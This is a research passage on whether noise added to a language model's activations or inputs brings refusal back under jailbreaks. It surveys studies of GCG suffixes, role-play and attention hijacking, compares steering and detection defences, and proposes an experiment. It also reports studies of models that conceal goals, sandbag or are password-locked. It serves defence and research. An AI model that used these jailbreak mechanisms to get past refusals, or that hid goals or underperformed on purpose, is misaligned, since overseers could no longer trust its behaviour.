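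They describe the noise as largely ineffective. The small gains came mostly from less coherent replies that happened to contain clues, such as an emoji associated with one gender. Sometimes the noisy model ignored the question and did what it normally did with the secret, such as giving a hint. Writing the opening words of the model's reply for it is much simpler, and it let the second model identify the secret more than 90% of the time for two of the three kinds of model.

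These failures matter for stochastic resonance because the secret was often readable inside the model. Giving the second model information from the activations improved its guesses. Noise may therefore fail to bring out a signal in the reply even when an outside observer can read it inside the model. Cywiński and colleagues also point out that a model can decline a direct question without drawing on the secret, which leaves little for noise to amplify.

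Earlier informal tests, posted online in 2025, had mixed results. Their author added random vectors to the activations of Qwen 2.5 7B, about a quarter of the way through the network. In one test, a mark beside the correct option in some worked examples led the model to choose a wrong answer to a new question. When asked why, the model usually didn't mention the mark, but it mentioned it more often with noise. Noise also helped when a prompt told the model to do arithmetic like a toddler who always makes mistakes, though only moderately when the model reasoned step by step.

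A password-locked model was much harder to unlock in the same series of tests. On 32 mathematics problems, noise didn't improve performance at temperature zero, and the best of 100 random vectors improved it only slightly at temperature 1. The author then trained the model on its best noisy answers, hoping to make rare successes reliable, but the noise didn't help there either.

Another team added noise to a model that they had trained to conceal a goal. At the best noise strength they found, the model revealed the goal in about 0.7% of its answers to probing questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.2% without noise. With this roughly fivefold increase, an investigator would need about 430 answers instead of about 2,000 for a 95% chance of at least one that reveals the goal. An effect that appears in 0.7% of replies would be close to useless as a defence against jailbreaks.

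A member of that team cautions against drawing broad conclusions from the result. The training specifically penalised the model for revealing its goal, which may have produced something like a reflex to avoid the subject. Noise might interfere more with a model that has to work out mid-answer what to hide. The team also tried only one form of noise, a single random vector added at every token in the middle layers.

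The contrast with Mistral Large fits this suggestion, since that model had reasoned its way to a wrong answer and noise removed the reasoning. The password-locked models fit less well, because training had built in their underperformance too, and noise still produced large improvements in the two that Tice and colleagues tested.

### Which behaviour is more fragile?

Tice and colleagues think that noise disrupts whatever is making the model underperform while leaving much of its ability intact. On this account, the suppression is more fragile than the ability it suppresses, so noise can restore the ability without helping a weak signal cross a threshold.

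In a jailbreak, the prompt's wording suppresses refusal, which noise might restore. When a model refuses a plain harmful request, the refusal suppresses an answer the model could give. If noise damages whatever keeps a model from using an ability, that would explain why it can recover hidden abilities and also weaken ordinary refusals, as it did in Shahani and colleagues' experiments.

Noise restores refusal only if it disables the jailbreak and leaves the model's ability to refuse intact. Suppose a noise level disables the jailbreak in 60% of draws and the ability to refuse in 30%, independently of each other. Refusal then returns in 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%, of draws. If the figures are swapped, refusal returns in 0.3 × 0.4, or 12%, of draws, and the model also answers 60% of the plain harmful requests that it refused without noise.

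The sandbagging experiments give some reason to expect the more favourable case, in which it takes less noise to break a jailbreak than to break refusal. Taylor and colleagues found that noise helped much more against instructions to underperform than against underperformance that came from training. A jailbreak also works through the prompt, whereas refusal comes from training. But Liu and colleagues' results for Llama 3 8B showed that training doesn't guarantee robustness to noise, and none of these experiments measured both noise levels in one model.

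## Does noise strengthen the signal or break the jailbreak?

In the worked threshold example, a plain harmful request has a signal of 1.4. A jailbreak subtracts 0.8, and the remaining 0.6 falls short of the threshold of 1. If the model refuses the jailbroken request once someone adds noise, there are at least four possible explanations:

- Amplification: the jailbreak still subtracts 0.8, but the noise happens to add the missing 0.4.
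- Disruption: the noise damages the wording that does the subtracting. If it removes more than half of the 0.8, the signal is back above the threshold.
- General shift: the noise makes the model readier to refuse anything, perhaps because garbled input looks suspicious.
- Degraded output: the model writes nonsense, and a judge or keyword search counts it as a refusal.

Amplification depends on randomness, because random noise can push the refusal signal over the threshold or further away from it, depending on the noise's direction. Disrupting the jailbreak doesn't require randomness, since deliberately deleting the disguise should work at least as well as damaging it at random.

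### The case for amplification

Role-play jailbreaks provide the best evidence for amplification. Chowdhury and colleagues measured how much of the internal gap between harmful and harmless requests survives inside a role-play. When the role-play turned a refusal into compliance, 75 to 80% of the gap remained at the request, but only 9 to 14% remained at the markers before the reply. When the model still refused, 26 to 30% remained at those markers. So some of the signal reaches the start of the reply even when a jailbreak succeeds, and more reaches it when the model refuses.

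These figures allow a rough estimate of what noise could achieve. Suppose the threshold is at 20% of the original gap, about midway between the two groups, and harmless role-play requests are at zero. With one draw of the best Gaussian noise, the model would then refuse harmful requests 14 to 26 percentage points more often than harmless ones. Ordinary variation between requests would reduce this benefit.

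*J-Anchor* (2026) describes a similar pattern in attacks that supply the opening words of the reply. As the attacker supplies more words, the model's refusal weakens faster than its recognition of harm. The paper's defence selectively restores refusal, using the model's state before the attack as a reference.

But these interventions restored a specific internal state rather than adding random noise. The direction that restores refusal can also distinguish poorly between harmful and harmless requests. When Chowdhury and colleagues reversed the average effect of adding a fictional scenario, refusals of harmless requests rose by 33.5 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B and 87.4 points in Gemma 2 9B. Noise along such a direction would also push many harmless requests over the refusal threshold.

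### The case for disruption

The strongest evidence for disruption comes from gibberish suffixes. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) took 1,000 successful GCG jailbreaks of Gemma 2 2B and blocked attention from the suffix to the chat markers just before the reply. The jailbreaks consistently failed and the model refused, although the prompt's text was unchanged. Blocking other routes out of the suffix only occasionally had this effect. Even when they started the reply with an agreeable opening, blocking the route to the markers stopped more than 60% of the jailbreaks for most suffixes.

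Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, found that jailbreaks draw a model's attention away from the harmful request. As a GCG suffix was optimised against Gemma 2 9B, the median attention head's attention to the request fell from about 0.8 to 0.3 of its level without a suffix. The researchers then replaced random parts of the text disguising the request with a meaningless placeholder. Replacing more of this text returned more attention to the request and made the attack succeed less often. This happened in four models, with gibberish suffixes, readable jailbreaks and prompts filled with examples of compliance.

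SmoothLLM's random edits had the same two effects on GCG prompts, but they also altered the request, so this doesn't prove that the returning attention caused the refusals. Ben-Tov and colleagues' experiment is more convincing because it changed only one route through the model.

Role-play jailbreaks also depend on parts of the model that can be disrupted. In Llama 3.1 8B, Chowdhury and colleagues replaced the outputs of three attention heads with those recorded when the prompt had no fictional scenario. The rate of harmful answers fell by 56.2 percentage points, and doing the same to random groups of heads didn't reproduce the effect.

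Finding the right part to disrupt may be difficult. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) tried to undo four successful attacks by switching off the three internal features that each attack had strengthened most. Refusal did not return in any of the four cases. This is a very small sample, but it is evidence against the idea that one or two strong features suppress refusal.

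### When both happen

*Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) looks for the smallest set of internal changes that would make a model refuse a particular jailbreak. At each step, the method compares the jailbroken prompt with the original request and estimates which feature, at which token, would do most to restore the first word of the model's reply to the original request. It then resets that feature to its value in the original request. In Llama 3.1 8B, six to eight changes in early layers were enough on average.

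For one readable jailbreak, two changes in a middle layer restored refusal. One strengthened a feature that responds to harmful requests, and the other weakened a feature that responds to harmless programming questions. The jailbreak had apparently weakened the sign of harm and added a misleading sign of harmlessness.

Disruption can also strengthen the harm signal. If noise damages a suffix that was drawing attention away from the request, more information about the request reaches the start of the reply. This raises the average signal as much as deliberately removing the suffix would, whereas amplification relies on the spread around an unchanged average. An experimenter therefore has to measure the average signal with and without noise, because a strong harm signal on the draws that led to refusal would fit both explanations.

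### Better separation or just more refusals?

Signal detection theory offers two measures that help to identify a general shift. With $H$ for the hit rate, $F$ for the false-alarm rate and $z$ for the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, they are

$$d' = z(H)-z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H)+z(F)\right]$$

A higher $d'$ means that refusals separate harmful from harmless requests better. A lower $c$ means that the model refuses more readily.

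Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, applied these measures to 13 models under different system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. The average $c$ was 0.302 with prompts that stressed refusal and 0.553 with prompts that stressed direct answers, and all 13 models had a lower $c$ with the refusal prompts. The effect on $d'$ was much smaller and varied between models.

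Input with no content can make a model stricter or looser toward harmful and harmless requests alike. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached a blank white image to harmful requests and to harmless ones that sound risky in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*. They tested 17 models that accept images, some with reasoning both on and off, for 22 settings in total. The image made the model clearly stricter in 10 settings and looser in 7. Wherever refusals of both kinds of request changed clearly, they changed in the same direction.

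In Gemma 3 12B, the image raised refusals of harmful requests from 76.9% to 92.5% and of harmless ones from 4.5% to 15.6%. Its $d'$ stayed at about 2.4, so the model became more likely to refuse in general but no better at recognizing harm, even though the difference between the two rates grew by 4.5 percentage points.

$d'$ doesn't reveal stochastic resonance either. In the worked example with Gaussian noise, it equals $0.6/\sigma$, which falls as the noise increases. Between noise levels of 0.4 and 0.68, the difference between the hit and false-alarm rates rises from 0.15 to 0.21, while $d'$ falls from 1.5 to 0.9. The noise makes the evidence worse but compensates for a threshold that is too high, and $d'$ doesn't depend on the threshold.

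This helps to distinguish the explanations. Disruption should raise $d'$, because it restores the signal of disguised harmful requests without making harmless ones look harmful. Amplification should raise the difference between the rates but normally not $d'$, although it can raise $d'$ if the detector's background variation has an unusual shape, as in the two-cluster example described earlier. A general shift towards refusal can also raise the difference without raising $d'$, so the experimenter has to check plain harmful requests to tell it from amplification. Symmetric noise makes the model answer some of these requests, whereas the shift doesn't.

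If the model refuses nothing in either group without noise, $d'$ is undefined. The usual correction adds half a refusal to each group, which puts $d'$ near zero. The first few refusals under noise can then look like better separation between the groups. Including some requests near the threshold avoids this.

### What each explanation predicts

Amplification can work only where the harm signal still exists and can still affect whether the model refuses. For role-play, noise should work best near the start of the reply, where the signal is weak. The useful part of the noise lies along the direction the model uses to determine whether to refuse. Removing that part should eliminate the benefit, and reversing it should make refusal less likely.

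If noise works by breaking the jailbreak, it should work best when added at the tokens that disguise the request, or along the path from those tokens to the reply. The direction of the noise should matter less than it does for amplification, because many different changes can spoil a brittle string. Once the noise is strong enough to damage the disguise, most random draws may lead to refusal, whereas a single draw of symmetric noise restores refusal through amplification less than half the time.

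| | Amplification | Disruption | General shift | Degraded output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where noise works | Where the weak signal still affects refusal | At the disguise, or before the model has used it | Wherever it biases the model towards refusal | Wherever it damages the model |
| Does direction matter? | Yes, and opposite draws have opposite effects | Little, if the disguise is brittle | Perhaps, but the average effect is towards refusal | Mostly the amount matters |
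| As noise increases | Benefit peaks; one draw restores refusal less than half the time | Refusals rise and may exceed half, until the noise damages the model | Refusals of everything rise | Apparent refusals rise with nonsense |
| Jailbreaks that respond | Those that leave a harm signal | Those with fragile wording | Those already near refusal | All, at high levels |
| Plain harmful requests | Model answers some it used to refuse | Little change at levels that spare refusal | More refusals | Nonsense replaces refusals |
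| Harmless requests | Some refusals, first of alarming ones | Few new refusals, even inside the disguise | More refusals, first of alarming ones | Nonsense that may count as refusal |

The next table scores the results described in earlier sections. A dash means that a result says little either way.

| Result | Amplification | Disruption | General shift | Degraded output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise strengths that restore refusal alternate with strengths that do nothing | Against | For | – | Against |
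| Noise works less well in deeper layers | Weakly against | For | – | – |
| Disturbed embeddings cluster near a few "anchor" tokens | – | Weakly for | – | – |
| Most single noisy copies of a GCG prompt fail | Against | For | – | – |
| Character edits suit GCG; word edits suit PAIR | Against | For | Against | – |
| Ordinary harmless prompts rarely trigger refusal | – | For | Against | Against |
| The harm direction restores more refusals than random directions | For | – | – | Against |
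| Activation noise weakens refusal of plain harmful requests | For | – | Against | – |

Disruption of the jailbreak explains the evidence best overall, especially for optimised suffixes. The alternating strengths that Lin and colleagues found are hard to explain if noise only raises or lowers one number. In a separate paper on disrupt-and-rectify smoothing, they found that character edits and word edits suit different attacks. This also supports disruption, because it ties the effect to the kind of wording that the noise damages.

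The small effect of noise in deeper layers is weak evidence for either explanation. Kumar and Ahuja found that the most useful changes were mostly at the words of the user's message in early layers, but shifted towards the chat markers in later ones. Under either explanation, noise added to the message's words in deeper layers may therefore miss the positions where the model decides whether to refuse. The anchor tokens are also weak evidence, since geometry alone might explain them.

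The low refusal rate on harmless prompts is evidence against a large general shift toward refusal. A small shift could still go unnoticed, because models are so far from refusing ordinary instructions. Zhang and colleagues' alarming but harmless requests are a more sensitive test. Models refused between 3.5% and 87.4% of them without an image, so the rate could rise or fall.

Noise could still amplify the harm signal in some jailbreaks. Most of the evidence for disruption comes from noise added to the text or embeddings, where it directly alters the disguise, and from attacks optimised by a program. Majority votes would also hide any amplification. Character edits didn't reliably stop the handwritten role-plays that Pratap and colleagues tested, which suggests that the wording is hard to disrupt. But the harm signal survives best in role-play, and no experiment described here has added fresh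 random noise to that signal near the start of the reply.

### An experiment that could decide

The experimenter would first sort successful jailbreaks by how far their activations extend along the harm and refusal directions. Measurements by Chua and colleagues suggest useful groups, such as persona prompts with a strong harm signal and code obfuscation with almost none. The experimenter should compare each group with harmless requests disguised in the same way.

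The experiment would test harmful requests, harmless requests, and harmless requests that sound alarming, both in each disguise and without one. The undisguised harmful requests would show how many existing refusals the noise removes. The disguised harmless requests would show whether the model recognises harm or just the disguise.

To test the importance of direction, the experimenter can split each random vector $n$ into two parts:

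$$n = (\hat r^{\top}n)\,\hat r + n_{\perp}$$

Three runs each add noise at the chat markers before the reply. The first adds only the part of the noise vector along the refusal direction $\hat r$, the second adds only the rest ($n_{\perp}$), and the third adds the whole vector. At the same $\sigma$, $n_{\perp}$ is about 64 times as long as the part along $\hat r$ in a model whose activation vectors have 4,096 entries, so it may damage the model at a much lower $\sigma$. The experimenter should therefore raise the noise along $\hat r$ well beyond the level that the model can tolerate in every direction. If refusals return only at those higher levels, amplification is possible, but ordinary noise, which acts in every direction, can't achieve it.

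Refusal may involve several directions, so a further run should remove the harm direction and the other known refusal directions from the perpendicular noise. Noise along one random direction would be a control of the right length.

Two more runs would add the same level of embedding noise to the same number of tokens, one only in the disguise and the other only in the request. This works for suffixes and fixed role-play texts, but not for PAIR, where the disguise and the request share the same words.

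Every run should start at zero noise and increase it in small steps, with fresh random numbers each time. Setting the temperature to zero would prevent sampling from adding more noise. With 200 requests per group, the difference between two refusal rates has a standard error of at most 5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect the 14-point effect estimated for role-play. More noise draws per request would show how often noise restores refusal, but they can't replace a varied set of requests.

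The judge should sort replies into refusals, answers and broken text. The experimenter should report both refusal rates, their difference, $d'$, and $c$, and count the refusals the noise removes as well as those it restores. It would also help to measure the average change the noise causes in the later layers, then add that average to the same layers in a run without noise. If this restores just as many refusals, the randomness was unnecessary.

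The following results would refute each explanation for a given group of jailbreaks:

- Amplification fails if noise along the refusal direction doesn't help at any level, although a fixed push along it does, and perpendicular noise restores refusal just as well as the whole vector.
- Disruption fails if noise on the disguise is no better than noise on the request, and masking the disguise or blocking its influence doesn't restore refusal either.
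- A general shift fails if refusals of disguised harmful requests rise while refusals of alarming harmless ones don't, with both starting near the threshold.
- Degraded output fails if the refusals remain after the experimenter excludes broken replies, and the model still does ordinary tasks properly at the same noise level.

The answer could differ between groups. Noise might break a suffix, amplify the signal in a role-play and do nothing useful for code obfuscation.

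### A fixed push or a direct reading

A defender who finds a usable refusal direction can push the model's activations along it every time instead of relying on random noise to do so. Xu tested this in *The Geometry of Jailbreaks*, a 2026 Dartmouth thesis, using optimised suffixes to jailbreak Llama 3.2 1B. The model gave harmful answers to only 47 of 800 requests, and Xu set 14 of these aside for testing. Xu calculated the push by subtracting the average activation in harmful answers from the average in refusals, over the first eight tokens of each reply.

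At a strength of 1.5, the push blocked 11 of the 14 harmful answers. Nine became refusals, and two became replies that were neither clearly refusals nor clearly harmful. All 50 benign responses remained benign. At a strength of 0.5, the push blocked ten harmful answers, all of which became refusals.

This is promising, but the pilot was small. With 11 successes in 14 attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 52% to 92%. None of the 50 benign prompts failed, but the true failure rate could still be about 6%. Xu also chose the best strength using results on these same prompts, and did not test a random push of equal length to see how much any disturbance would achieve.

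A fixed push mainly moves the threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) reports a related result for models deciding whether to act. Training a model to imitate a steered copy of itself changed how readily it acted but didn't significantly change how well it recognised when action was warranted. A random direction of the same length didn't cause this shift. A push therefore restores refusal selectively only if harmful and harmless requests are already separated enough at the point where the push is applied.

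The defender can also read the signal directly and block the reply if the signal is too high. Latent Guard reads it at the end of the request, before a role-play weakens it on the way to the reply. Xu's detector reads the first eight tokens of the reply. Its published accuracy of 88.3% and F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.481 imply that it caught 13 of the 14 harmful answers and wrongly flagged 27 of 226 refusals. Blocking a refusal does little harm, but the test included only replies to harmful requests, so it doesn't show how many ordinary answers the detector would block.

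If amplification is possible, a signal must exist that separates disguised harmful requests from harmless ones. In principle, a detector could read that signal without disturbing the model, but finding the signal is difficult in practice.

A fixed push along even a poor guess at the refusal direction can move a model further towards refusal than noise of the same length. Noise spread over 4,096 entries typically has only 1/64 of its length along any one direction, so a fixed push does better if its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is above about 0.016. In Llama 2, the harm and refusal directions have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, but a push along the harm direction would still move the model about six times as far towards refusal as a typical draw of noise of the same length.

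The case for noise is stronger when the defender can't see or change the model's activations. Someone who uses a model through a company's interface can still alter the prompt and check whether the model then refuses. Disrupting a jailbreak may also work when it leaves no harm signal for a detector to read. Deliberate methods are also an alternative to noise here. Hu and colleagues sharpened the model's attention to concentrate it on fewer prompt tokens. This worked significantly better than SmoothLLM and needed no extra computation.

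Noise may also help investigators study a model before anyone knows which direction matters. They may need only one informative result from many attempts, as in Tice and colleagues' search for hidden abilities. If some random disturbances restore refusal, investigators can compare them with those that don't, look for a direction that distinguishes the two groups, and test a fixed push along it on new jailbreaks.
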